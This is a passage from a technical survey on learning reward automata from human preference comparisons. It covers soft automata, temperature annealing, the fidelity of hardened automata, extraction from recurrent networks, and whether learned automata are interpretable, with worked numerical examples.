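A Mealy machine partly avoids this because it always reads the first symbol in the start state. But its other states remain interchangeable, and gradient descent gives them identical updates, so even a 30-state machine would behave like a two-state machine.

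Training usually starts from random logits and rewards. The differences among the logits and among the rewards should not be too small. In a Moore machine, if the rewards and transition probabilities differ from equal values by about 0.01, the expected returns of two equal-length words differ by only about 0.0001. Different random starts can also lead to different machines, so an engineer needs several runs, as with the alternating search.

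Gradients can also become very small on long words. Suppose a two-state automaton stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise switches. The effect of an early key on the state distribution is then multiplied by 0.8 at each step. Only 1.2% of it remains after 20 steps, so a reward at a distant door gives almost no gradient for the transition at the key. If the probability of staying is 0.99, 67% remains after 20 steps.

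The signal can fade faster in machines with more states. If the logits start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the effect of an earlier state shrinks by a factor of roughly 2.4 per step with 10 states and roughly 8 with 100 states. Short words, or pairs in which the important event comes near the end, are therefore useful early in training. Once the transitions are nearly deterministic, the signal can persist over many more steps.

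Nearly deterministic transitions also have a disadvantage, because their gradients are small. In a row with two possible next states, the gradient contains the factor p × (1 − p) / τ. At τ = 1, this factor is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. If transitions become nearly deterministic too early in training, gradient descent may be unable to correct them.

### Temperature annealing

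Umili and Capobianco deal with this trade-off by lowering the temperature during training. Their model learns to accept or reject words, so each state has a probability of being an accepting state instead of a reward. The model predicts a word's label from the state distribution at the end of the word, and the loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the correct label. Training starts at τ = 1 because starting with a low temperature can prevent the model from learning properly. After each pass through the data, the algorithm multiplies τ by 0.999.

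This schedule lowers τ very gradually, reaching only 0.82 after 200 passes, the length of the longest runs in Umili and Capobianco. At that temperature, logits of 1 and 0 give a split of 77% to 23%, only slightly sharper than at the start. The paper reports that the soft and discrete versions begin to match in accuracy at a temperature of around 0.8. Most of the sharpening must therefore have come from training, which moved the logits apart, rather than from the falling temperature.

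The accept and reject labels probably explain why. If a machine follows the right transition with probability 0.99 at each step, it has only a 74% chance of making no mistakes on a word of 30 symbols, so making each step more certain lowers the loss. Noisy comparisons don't push the transitions toward certainty in this way, since the soft machine above already matches a 73% preference exactly with p = 0.62.

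Annealing would therefore have to change the transition probabilities more when training on comparisons. In that example, lowering the temperature to 0.1 with the same logits raises p from 0.62 to 0.99, and refitting the rewards brings D back to 1. But the result depends on the initial value of p. If p starts at 0.2, training on the same comparison stops at p = 0.48 and D = 2.06. Lowering the temperature then shifts the transition towards the wrong state, unless further training first raises p above one half.

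At the end, Umili and Capobianco set the temperature to 0.00001, which amounts to choosing the most probable transition in each row. They then use Hopcroft's algorithm to merge states that accept exactly the same continuations, so they can start with many more states than the task needs.

### Tests on the Tomita languages

Umili and Capobianco first tested their method on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark for learning automata that consists of seven sets of words over two symbols. The correct automata have two to five states. The training sets contain 315 to 3,423 words of up to 30 symbols, and the test words have 90 symbols. They tried models with 10, 30 and 100 states, ran each five times with different random seeds, and reported the best size for each language.

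They compared the model with three alternatives:

- DFA-inductor uses a logical constraint solver to find the smallest automaton that agrees with every label.
- L\* extraction first trains a recurrent neural network, then uses the network as the teacher for the L\* algorithm.
- DFA Generator is an earlier neural network with a similar structure to DeepDFA, but without outputs that become discrete.

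DeepDFA and DFA-inductor both found automata with 100% test accuracy and the correct number of states for all seven languages. L\* extraction succeeded on six, but on the other language its automata averaged 171 states instead of three, with 91% accuracy. DFA Generator often found the wrong number of states and had only 85% accuracy on one language.

Test accuracy alone is weak evidence here. Five of the languages have test sets of only 20 words. On one of them, DFA Generator scored 100% with a one-state automaton, which must give the same answer for every word. The correct state counts are therefore more convincing than the perfect accuracy.

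The methods differed more when Umili and Capobianco reversed 1% of the training labels. DFA-inductor ran out of memory on five languages. On the other two, it found automata with 12 and 10 states instead of two and three, because its automaton must reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. DeepDFA again had perfect test accuracy on all seven languages at its best size. The main results list the correct number of states for each language, but the detailed results list three instead of four for one of them.

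In a separate test on that language, Umili and Capobianco reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels and trained models with 200 states. With up to 15% of the labels reversed, the models kept perfect test accuracy and about the right number of states. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 15% of people disagree with the majority when the difference in return is about 1.7 / β. This suggests that gradient training can handle a realistic amount of disagreement, but the test covered only one small language with independent random errors.

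### Larger random automata

The other tests used random automata with a nominal size of 10, 20 or 30 states and two or three symbols. Each setting had five automata, with between about 3,300 and 13,600 training words. The models had 100 states for the two smaller sizes and 200 for the largest. The table gives DeepDFA's average results.

| Nominal states | Symbols | Accuracy, correct labels | States found | Accuracy, 1% wrong labels | States found |
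|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 8.0 | 93.6% | 11.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 10.6 | 95.1% | 37.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 100% | 14.0 | 99.6% | 14.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 99.9% | 18.7 | 96.0% | 34.9 |
| 30 | 2 | 100% | 22.6 | 99.6% | 22.6 |
| 30 | 3 | 100% | 28.0 | 98.7% | 55.1 |

Some random automata have fewer distinct states than their nominal size. For example, DFA-inductor found that the smallest correct automata averaged 7.8 states when the nominal size was 10 and there were two symbols. DeepDFA's state counts are therefore close to the true ones when the labels are correct.

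The results with correct labels are averages over the best five of ten runs for each automaton. For ten states and two symbols, averaging over all ten runs lowers the accuracy from 100% to 97.7%, so some runs ended with poor automata. Keeping the best runs is reasonable if the choice is based on separate validation data, but a user should expect to train the model several times. The results with wrong labels include all ten runs. With three symbols, the wrong labels made the learned automata much larger than the true ones, although accuracy stayed above 95%.

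With correct labels, DFA-inductor was perfectly accurate for up to 20 nominal states but ran out of memory at 30. For 20 states and three symbols, it averaged 857 seconds, compared with 55 for DeepDFA. DeepDFA took around 15 minutes at 30 states. With even 1% of the labels wrong, DFA-inductor could not solve any of the random problems. L\* extraction was between 62% and almost 100% accurate with correct labels, and its automata averaged between 16 and 390 states. DFA Generator exceeded the two-hour limit in all but the smallest setting, which fits earlier reports that its gradients vanish for automata with more than five states.

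DeepDFA also needed many extra states. For an automaton with 20 states and three symbols, Umili and Capobianco tried model sizes from 10 to 120 states and got the best results with at least 70. This may be because a larger random machine is more likely to contain a useful partial structure at the start. But a model with 70 states and three symbols needs 14,700 transition logits, while the true automaton's transition table has only 60 entries.

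This is a concern for comparisons because each one carries less information than a label. An accept or reject label directly identifies which kind of state a single word ends in. If half the words are accepted, a correct label provides up to 0.69 nats of information, while a comparison with a 73% majority improves the expected log-likelihood by only 0.11 nats over guessing 50%. By this rough measure, the 3,300 labels in the smallest training sets carry as much information as about 20,000 such comparisons. DeepDFA's success with thousands of labels therefore does not show that the same method would work with a few hundred human choices.

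### Learning from observed rewards

The same group has also applied soft automata to reinforcement learning. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses a soft Moore machine in which each state has a probability distribution over a finite list of possible rewards. A neural network replaces the labelling function and converts a camera image or a position into probabilities for the symbols, and the state update averages over the symbols as well as the transitions. The loss compares the predicted reward with the observed reward at every step.

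The model could in principle learn the network, transitions and rewards together. In the experiments, however, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco gave it the correct automaton and trained only the network. They left learning the automaton to future research, so the experiments did not test whether the model can recover it. The agents had to visit items in a grid, sometimes in a fixed order, and in some tasks avoid others. With five random seeds per task, they performed almost as well as agents with a conventional reward machine and a correct labelling function, and usually much better than agents with a recurrent network.

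*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes this assumption. Its model learns the symbols, the transitions and the reward of each state from sequences of observations and rewards. The model takes the list of possible reward values from the agent's experience, so it only has to learn which value belongs to each state. The agent trains at the same time, using the current observation and the model's distribution over automaton states.

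Dewidar and Umili tested eight tasks in two versions of a grid world, one with coordinates as input and one with images. Four tasks required the agent to visit two or three items, in any order or in sequence. The other four also required it to avoid one or two items. They ran each task with five random seeds and used models with 5 or 30 states. They set the number of symbols to the correct value of five and kept the temperature at 0.5 throughout.

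Agents with this model generally earned more reward during training than agents with a recurrent network. The advantage was largest in the tasks with items to avoid, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the immediate penalty for touching one. The number of states made little difference. Dewidar and Umili measured only training rewards, so the experiment does not show whether the model recovered the true automaton or whether its learned symbols mean anything to a person. The model could also help an agent without becoming deterministic, since the agent uses the state probabilities directly.

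*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) returns to the case where the automaton is known and only the symbols have to be learned. Despite its title, the paper leaves learning the automaton to future work. It is still useful because it tests how the frequency of feedback affects gradient training. The dense reward changes whenever the agent gets closer to completing the task in the automaton, while the sparse reward comes only when the agent completes the task or makes it impossible.

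With dense rewards and ten random seeds, agents again performed nearly as well as those with correct symbols, especially when the input was a position. With sparse rewards, they learned to avoid forbidden items but often failed to visit the required ones. Exploration was part of the problem, since agents with correct symbols also struggled, but the sparse rewards also gave the network too little information to learn what each item was. A comparison provides even less direct feedback, with only one answer for two whole trajectories.

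In another, somewhat more encouraging experiment in the 2026 paper, the model learned to recognise handwritten digits from labels that indicated only whether a whole sequence satisfied a known rule. The training sequences had at most five images, and the model was also accurate on sequences of 10 and 15. A single signal at the end of a sequence can therefore be enough when the sequences are short and the automaton is fixed.

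### Adapting the models to comparisons

Training these models on comparisons requires changing their outputs, loss and final simplification. Unrestricted real numbers replace the accept probabilities or reward categories, and the model sums their expected values over all steps of a word to get the word's return. Both words in a pair go through the same automaton, and the comparison loss applies to the difference between their returns. The temperature τ should affect only the transitions. DeepDFA also divides its output logits by τ, but doing this to real-valued rewards would make every return grow in magnitude as τ fell.

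As in the logistic fit, the rewards need a penalty in case the answers are unanimous. The expected-return loss adds the risk that larger rewards can make up for uncertain transitions. Gradually lowering the temperature and then doing a logistic fit of the rewards for the final table would address this risk in simple cases like the key-and-door example.

Hopcroft's algorithm also needs to be modified, because it merges two states only if their outputs are identical, and rewards fitted to noisy comparisons will almost never be exactly equal. A model that starts with 100 states might therefore keep nearly all of its reachable states. An algorithm could instead try merging states with similar rewards, refit the remaining values, and keep the merge if the penalised likelihood improves.

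Gradient descent can also start from a table that the alternating search has already found. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco insert a known automaton by setting the logit of each correct transition to 1 and all the others to 0. In an eight-state machine, this gives the correct transition a probability of 28% at τ = 1 and 99.97% at τ = 0.1. An engineer could choose a temperature between these values, so that the machine begins close to the table but can still change. Starting from a table would also need far fewer states than a random start, though nobody has tested it on comparisons.

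Two recent methods use parts of this approach, but neither learns the states of an automaton. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) trains a neural reward function with the Bradley-Terry loss on summed rewards, but the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) fits a linear reward to simulated preferences by gradient descent. The simulated answers have an average Bradley-Terry probability of 90%.

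The closest match is *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026). It first groups a person's situations and actions into discrete categories, then fits a reward for each combination with a Bradley-Terry loss. Each pair contains an expert trajectory and a negative example, and the expert trajectory is always preferred, so the pairs are not human comparisons. The categories also stay fixed while the method learns the rewards, whereas a soft automaton would use the same gradient to revise its transitions. None of these methods or the soft automata above learns both transitions and real-valued rewards from human comparisons.

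## How closely the final discrete automaton matches the trained model

Gradient training produces a soft automaton, but a readable table needs a single next state in each entry. The usual conversion, called hardening, keeps only the most probable transition in each row. The hardened model's predictions can differ from those of the soft automaton, and fidelity is the degree to which the two models agree. Fidelity also matters when an engineer trains a recurrent neural network as a reward model and then extracts an automaton from it.

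### Fidelity and accuracy

An automaton can closely match its soft version and still mispredict people's preferences. Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer kd to dk, and gradient descent finds the machine that tracks doors instead of keys. Its transitions are nearly deterministic, so hardening them changes almost nothing. With β = 1 and a small penalty on the rewards, the reward for a key is +0.5 before the first door and −0.5 after it. For a new pair, kk and kd, the returns are 1 and 0.5, so the machine predicts that 62% of people prefer kk. If people's choices follow the key-and-door machine, 73% prefer kd.

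The discrete machine can also differ from the soft one because the soft one was wrong. The soft machine in the previous section, which reached "has key" with probability 0.62, predicted that 80% of people prefer kkd to dkk. Hardening it and refitting the rewards lowers the prediction to 73%, which is correct for people whose preferences follow the key-and-door machine.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained neural networks that classified every training and test word correctly, but the automata extracted from them showed that some of the networks had not learned the intended rule. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) mention earlier experiments in which the extracted rules classified long sequences more accurately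 than the networks did.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained a soft decision tree on 2,000 comparisons generated from a known reward. A soft tree sends each step down its branches with learned probabilities. In the task, CartPole, an agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole upright. Agents averaged 190.9 out of a possible 200 when trained on the soft tree's rewards and 200.0 when trained on the hardened tree's. When the cart started near the edge of the track, these scores fell to 8.8 and 7.7, while agents trained on the true reward averaged 172.0. Hardening made little difference in either setting. Neither version had learned the preference for staying on the track, because in the training data the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge.

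### What hardening does to a fading memory

A soft machine with only two states can make the effect of a key fade gradually. This example adds a third symbol, s, for an ordinary step. The symbol k always leads to "has key". From "has key", any other symbol leaves the machine there with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns it to "no key". The reward for a door is 1 in "has key" and 0 in "no key". If the agent picks up a key, takes ten ordinary steps and then reaches a door, the expected reward is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. After 30 steps it is about 0.04.

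Hardening changes the probability of staying in "has key" from 0.9 to 1. The machine then stays in that state permanently, and a door is worth 1 however long ago the agent picked up the key. If the probability were 0.4, hardening would change it to 0, and the machine would leave "has key" after one step.

This matters if people's judgements fade. Early and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people rating a past experience gave extra weight to its most recent moments. A deterministic machine can approximate the fading by counting the steps since the last key, with a separate door reward for each count. It needs 23 states to keep every door reward within 0.05 of the soft machine's value. The comparisons then have to cover many different delays, whereas the soft machine describes all the delays with one probability and one reward.

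Suppose that 100 people compare kd with dk, and another 100 compare the same sequences with ten ordinary steps between the key and the door. If the answers match the soft machine's predictions, 73% prefer the key first without the delay and 59% with it, and the soft machine has a log-likelihood of −126.0. The hardened machine predicts 73% for both questions, which lowers the log-likelihood to −130.9. Refitting the rewards reduces the door's value to 0.66 and both predictions to 66%, for a log-likelihood of −128.4. This recovers about half of the drop in log-likelihood, but both predictions are now wrong.

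### Whether annealing solves the problem

Lowering the temperature during training seems to avoid this loss, because hardening barely changes a machine whose transition probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. The table gives the results of testing this on the fading-memory machine, with its logits fixed and its rewards refitted at each lower temperature.

| Temperature | Probability of staying | Weight of a key after ten steps | Log-likelihood, soft | Log-likelihood, hardened |
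|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.35 | −126.0 | −128.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.88 | −127.8 | −128.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.00 | −128.4 | −128.4 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the soft and hardened machines make the same predictions, but only because annealing has removed the soft machine's fading memory and made its fit worse. The hardened machine fits no better than before.

In real training, the logits can also change. If the data favour a fading memory, gradient descent can move the two logits closer together as the temperature falls, so the probability of staying in the same state remains near 0.9. The full loss then appears at the final hardening step.

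*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) analyses the same problem for networks that learn a probability for each possible logic gate at each position and then keep the most probable one. The paper distinguishes the loss caused by this conversion from the gap between the final discrete network and the best possible discrete network. That gap can remain even if the conversion causes no loss. Gerlach proves that it can stay at a fixed size even when training finds an optimal soft network and the distribution at every position is arbitrarily close to putting all its probability on one gate.

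The proof uses networks with more and more gates, so that many small uncertainties add up, as they do when an automaton with nearly deterministic transitions reads a long word.

Gerlach also trained such networks to classify images, then fixed one gate at a time to its most probable choice and measured the change in the loss. The entropy of a gate's distribution predicted this change poorly. A gradient-based estimate predicted it well, but picking the gate with the best estimate could make the loss much worse. These estimates are unnecessary for a small automaton. One with four states and five symbols has 20 rows, so an engineer can try every destination in each row, refit the rewards and compare the likelihoods directly. This amounts to starting the alternating search from the trained model.

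Automated searches for neural-network architectures provide some evidence of a similar trade-off. In *PEML* (2026), a method that adds random noise to the soft choices lost 0.6 points when the architecture became discrete, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary softmax, but its final accuracy was lower. The 0.1-point difference is too small to be strong evidence. *DASH* (2026) lowers the temperature during its search and then retrains the chosen discrete architecture. This retraining serves the same purpose as refitting an automaton's rewards.

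Another option is straight-through training, which uses the hard transitions to compute predictions during training and the soft ones only to compute gradients. The survey *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) describes an experiment that compared it with ordinary soft training on a task whose correct discrete structure was known. Soft training converged faster and depended less on its starting point, but straight-through training was better at recovering the correct structure. For someone who wants to read the automaton, the better recovery may justify the less stable training.

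### What soft trees lost when they became discrete

The most direct evidence about hardening a reward model trained on comparisons comes from Kalra and Brown's trees. They train the branches and rewards together by gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, whereas some other reward trees are found by search. The soft reward for a step is the average of all the leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The hard reward is that of the most probable leaf.

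Besides CartPole, Kalra and Brown used grid worlds in which each cell shows a handwritten digit whose value is the cell's reward. The smaller task had digits from 0 to 3 and a tree with four leaves, and the larger had digits from 0 to 9 and a tree of depth four. They tried interpolated leaves, which can give any reward between a minimum and a maximum, and class leaves, which have a probability for each value on a fixed list. The table shows the share of 25,000 held-out pairs that each reward model ordered correctly.

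| Digits | Leaves | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | interpolated | 96.5% | 94.1% | 99.2% |
| 0–3 | class | 77.6% | 77.1% | 99.2% |
| 0–9 | interpolated | 90.8% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| 0–9 | class | 72.7% | 68.5% | 92.4% |

In the smaller task, the tree with class leaves lost the least from hardening because its branch probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. It was still far less accurate than the tree with interpolated leaves, so a small loss from hardening is no evidence of a good fit. The two trees also differed in the rewards their leaves could give, so the sharp branches may not have caused the low accuracy.

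Hardening affected the agents' returns less than it affected preference accuracy. In the larger task, agents trained on the soft tree with interpolated leaves achieved 97.3% of the best possible return, compared with 92.9% for those trained on the hard tree. The loss in preference accuracy was about twice as large, so an agent's return can understate the harm from hardening.

The results for two Atari games were less clear. Hardening reduced the mean of the middle half of the scores from 94.9 to 64.1 in Beam Rider but raised it from 12.8 to 16.6 in Breakout. When Kalra and Brown added a penalty to make the trees use their branches equally, hardening lowered this mean in both games. The scores varied widely over the ten random seeds, and a neural network did better than every tree. Kalra and Brown suggest that hard rewards may give an agent too little guidance during training. This would be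 a problem even if the hard rewards described people's preferences correctly.

The hard trees kept the leaf values from soft training. Refitting those values might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, since the fit is again a logistic regression once the branches are fixed. A wrong transition in an automaton can affect every later reward in the word, whereas these trees choose a branch afresh at every step, so one wrong choice affects only one reward.

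### Recurrent reward models

Instead of training a soft automaton, an engineer can train a recurrent network and look for discrete states in its hidden vectors. Early and colleagues did this in 2022 with reward models trained on computed returns. Besides the key-and-treasure task described earlier, they used four others:

- In "timer", the treasure costs the agent 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards.
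- In "moving", the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- In "charger", the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.
- In "lunar lander", a spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

Early and colleagues compared a memoryless network with three recurrent designs. One recurrent design predicted only the return, so they calculated each step's reward as the change in the predicted return. The other two predicted a reward at each step and added them up, and one of these also gave the reward layer direct access to the current step. On the key task, the return-only design had the lowest return error, 0.36, but its mean squared error on the step rewards was 0.010, almost as high as the memoryless network's 0.011. The design with direct access reached 0.001. A model can therefore fit whole trajectories well and still estimate the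 individual rewards poorly. This is also a concern when fitting to preference comparisons, because they too are made between whole trajectories.

The design with direct access was also fairly robust to label noise. Early and colleagues swapped the return labels of up to half the trajectories in every task except lunar lander. Except for reward error on the timer task, this design outperformed the memoryless network trained on correct labels until at least 30% of its own labels were swapped. In lunar lander, many training runs got stuck, and the reported errors cover only the best five of ten networks. Early and colleagues left pairwise rankings to future work.

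All the recurrent networks in these tasks had two-dimensional hidden vectors, which Early and colleagues could plot directly. In the best design, the vectors formed separate groups for "key" and "no key", but they also varied with the agent's horizontal position, which has no effect on the reward. An extracted automaton might turn this variation into unnecessary states. In the timer task, the vectors lay along a curve that represented time, with a sparse stretch around step 50. In the charger task, they tracked the amount of charge, which rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. An exact automaton would need 51 states, one for each level, and a smaller one would have to round the charge.

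### Extracting an automaton from a network

In the older extraction method, an engineer runs the network on many words, records its hidden vector after each symbol and uses a clustering algorithm to group similar vectors. Each group becomes a state, and its transition for a symbol leads to the group the network enters after reading that symbol. A standard minimisation algorithm then removes duplicate states.

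Errors arise when a group contains vectors that behave differently. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains that two vectors in one group may move to different groups on the same symbol, which leaves the automaton without a unique next state. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that using too few groups can therefore make a deterministic network look random. Choosing the more common destination resolves the conflict, but every word whose vector moved to the other group may then end up in the wrong state.

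Muškardin and colleagues tested how well the groups correspond to true automaton states. They trained networks on 59 regular languages with known automata and analysed the 1,350 networks with at least 80% accuracy. They used entropy to measure how many different true states each group's vectors came from, with zero meaning a single state. With eight times as many groups as true states, k-means clustering gave a score of zero for 58% of the networks. The average score was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst was 0.67.

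Another clustering method, mean shift, scored perfectly on almost 99% of the networks in one setting, but it sometimes made 1,500 groups from about 2,500 vectors. The vectors in a group of one or two almost certainly share a state, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that the networks have discrete states. When Muškardin and colleagues gave a logistic regression the true state of each vector, it separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. The networks therefore usually contained the information needed to tell the states apart, but it was harder to find without knowing the true automaton.

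Weiss and colleagues' 2017 method does not fix the groups in advance. It uses the network as the teacher for the L\* algorithm and compares each automaton that L\* proposes with a rough map of the network, which at first puts all hidden vectors in one group. When the automaton and the map disagree about a word, the method checks the network's own classification to see which is wrong. It then gives the word to L\* as a counterexample if the automaton is wrong, or splits a group in the map if the map is wrong.

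Every state in the final automaton therefore reflects a real difference in how the network treats some words. But even if the automaton and the map agree completely, both may differ from the network. DeepDFA's comparison showed that this kind of extraction can also produce far too many states. Weiss and colleagues set time and size limits because the search can take a long time and exceed 30,000 states.

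A reward network adds another difficulty because its outputs are real numbers that are rarely exactly equal. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) handle this problem for networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence by treating two outputs as equal if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, 0.50 matches 0.54 and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58. The algorithm therefore has to split any group whose members do not all match each other.

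When rewards are summed, even a small tolerance can matter. If the automaton's reward is too high by 0.05 at every step, the return of a 20-symbol word is too high by 1. With β = 1, that changes a prediction of 50% to 73%. The tolerance should therefore depend on word length, and the engineer should check returns as well as step rewards.

Recent work has tried to make extraction more reliable or more widely applicable:

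- *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) changes the network's design and training so that its states are easier to extract.
- *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) joins hidden vectors that lie within a set distance of each other. It leaves a transition undefined if the network never made it in the sample, and in its case studies it replays every recorded trajectory to check the result.
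- Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata that can read very large or infinite alphabets, such as continuous measurements.
- *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) tests whether small changes to the input alter an extracted automaton's answer. Its guarantee covers only the automaton, because the network may still change its answer where the automaton does not.

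These methods start from classifiers, controllers and other sequence models. None of them starts from a reward network trained on human comparisons.

### What a study should measure

A study should report the comparison log-likelihood of the soft model, of the hardened automaton with its original rewards, and of the hardened automaton after refitting. In the fading-memory example, these are −126.0, −130.9 and −128.4. The drop from the first to the third is the loss due to the structure. The study should also use held-out comparisons, since hardening can improve predictions by removing a compromise that fitted only the training pairs. A short search from the hardened table also helps, because a better discrete automaton may be only one or two redirects away.

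The second measurement is the entropy of the state distribution h_t, averaged over the steps of many words:

H(h_t) = −(sum over q of h_t[q] × ln h_t[q]).

The entropy of the state distribution is zero when the machine is certainly in one state and ln n when all n states are equally likely. The entropy of individual transitions can be misleadingly low. In the fading-memory machine, the transition out of "has key" on an ordinary step has an entropy of 0.33 nats, but ten steps after a key the state distribution has an entropy of 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69. High entropy is harmless if the probability is split between two states with the same rewards and futures, so the entropy needs to be read alongside the likelihoods.

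Comparing the models on words longer than those in training shows whether small differences between them build up. A study should compare the predicted probabilities as well as which word each model ranks higher. With 30 ordinary steps between the key and the door, the soft machine predicts that 51% of people prefer the key first, and the refitted hard machine predicts 66%. Both rank the same word higher, but their predictions differ in how strong the preference is. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which extracts automata from records of AI agents' actions, suggests two further tests: whether an automaton rejects real sequences after their events have been shuffled, and whether its structure stays the same when the data are split differently. A reward automaton does not reject words, but an engineer can check whether shuffling changes its returns in the same way as it changes the soft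 machine's.

Finally, a study should train an agent on the automaton's rewards and compare the two models on the trajectories it produces. The agent learns to seek whatever the automaton rewards most, including behaviour that is rare or absent in the comparisons. In the fading-memory example with a door reward of 1, suppose one agent picks up a key and then reaches 20 doors, taking 21 steps. Another agent uses its 21 steps to pick up four keys and reach 17 doors, with four doors after each of the first three keys and five after the last. The hardened machine gives them returns of 20 and 17, while the soft machine gives them 8.8 and 14.4. An agent trained on the hardened rewards would therefore learn to pick up one key and never return for another, although the soft machine scores this much lower. Asking people to compare a few of these new trajectories would show which model is closer to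 their preferences.

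## What a person can learn from reading the automaton

Researchers often choose an automaton over a neural network because people can read it. Dewidar and Umili call their model far more explainable than ordinary deep reinforcement learning because automata are finite and compact. Bewley and Lecue make a related case for reward trees. Nobody has a direct measure of whether a learned reward matches what people want, so someone has to judge the match by understanding how the reward works. For a reward automaton, this argument has four premises:

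1. The automaton is small enough to read.
2. Its symbols mean something to the reader.
3. The comparisons require its states, so each state is evidence about people's preferences and not an accident of the search.
4. A reader can work out from the table how the automaton will score a new trajectory.

### Does the automaton stay small?

The two-state key-and-door machine has only four table entries, so anyone can read it. Larger machines grow quickly when the data contain errors. In Umili and Capobianco's largest tests with three symbols, reversing 1% of the labels raised the average number of states from 28 to 55, which increased the table from 84 entries to 165.

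Minimisation removes unreachable states, but it doesn't merge duplicate states if noise has given them slightly different rewards. Suppose a search returns a version of the key-and-door machine with separate states for one key and for two or more. Of 100 people, 73 prefer kd to dk, and of another 100, 76 prefer kkd to dkk. With β = 1, a door is worth 0.99 more after one key than without a key, and 1.15 more after two. Hopcroft's algorithm therefore keeps both states. Shifting rewards between transitions without affecting any comparison can also hide duplicates.

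Merging the two states and refitting gives a single value of 1.07. The log-likelihood falls by only 0.12 nats, while the BIC penalty falls by 2.6, so the merge is worthwhile. But with 5,000 answers to each question and the same shares, merging would lower the log-likelihood by 5.9 nats and the penalty by only 4.6, so the extra state would stay. More data can therefore make an automaton more accurate and harder to read. An engineer who wants a readable automaton may have to accept a slightly worse fit, and should report how much worse it is.

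### Do the symbols mean anything?

When an engineer writes the labelling function, k means "picked up a key" because the engineer defined it that way. *LATMOS* (2025), which learns a robot's task automaton from observations, treats relying on handcrafted symbols as a weakness of earlier methods. Without handcrafting, the engineer has less work to do, but the symbols no longer come with names.

Krug and Neider keep part of the meaning in the automaton by putting formulas on its transitions. In one of their tasks, a robot visits the left inner office, then the right inner office, then its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. An ordinary reward machine labels the second transition F, for the right inner office, while theirs uses a condition on the robot's coordinates. This condition is exact and removes the need for a separate labelling program, which could contain mistakes, but a reader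 needs a map to recognise the office.

A method that learns the symbols can recover the right groups without any names. In their 2026 work on raw trajectories, Shehab and colleagues tested a robot that patrols four rooms in a 4 × 4 grid. Their algorithm grouped the cells correctly and found 36 solutions, which differ only in how they number the automaton's states and symbols. A person can name the groups of cells by looking at the 16 cells on a map.

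Symbols learned from images are harder to name. Dewidar and Umili's network converts a 64 × 64 colour picture into probabilities for five symbols, and training does not require a symbol to match a human concept. Suppose one learned symbol appears for both keys and lamps. The state it leads to means "has touched a key or a lamp". A reader who calls this state "has key" will make wrong predictions in any room where the agent touches only a lamp.

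An engineer can show people sample images for each symbol, ask them to name it, and test the name on new images. The names need to be very reliable, because if each name fits 95% of the time and errors are independent, all the names in a 20-symbol word will fit only 36% of the time.

Even correct state names can mislead readers. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which trained computer scientists, when reading formal specifications that referred to real things, tended to reason about those things informally instead of following the logic. Someone who reads the name "has key" may assume that the agent still has the key after opening a door, although the table may return the machine to "no key". Showing readers the transitions with neutral names and then with meaningful ones would show how much they rely on the names.

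### Do the data require these states?

Very different automata can fit the same evidence. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer machines from an agent's exact action probabilities after each history of labels. In one task, a robot has to stack blocks in two arrangements in a set order, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four states, and the algorithm found more than 1,000 four-state models that fit the robot's behaviour.

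With a limit of three states, it found only one model, apart from renumbering its states, and that model has one state fewer than the true machine. After success or failure, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random in both cases and its behaviour does not distinguish them. A size limit can therefore lead to a unique but incorrect model. Comparisons might help here, because people can say that they prefer success to failure.

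An engineer can test a structure learned from comparisons by resampling the answers and repeating the whole search. Suppose 100 people answer each of three questions about sequences of keys (k) and doors (d). They split evenly between d and k, 73 prefer kd to kk, and 65 prefer kdd to kdk. The third share should match the second (73%) if the agent keeps the key after a door, and the first (50%) if the door uses it up. The observed 65% lies between the two. The best two-state machine keeps the key, and its log-likelihood is 1.6 nats higher than that of the machine that uses it up.

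The engineer now draws 100 answers to each question at random from the original 100, with replacement, and refits every two-state table. Repeating this many times gives approximately these results:

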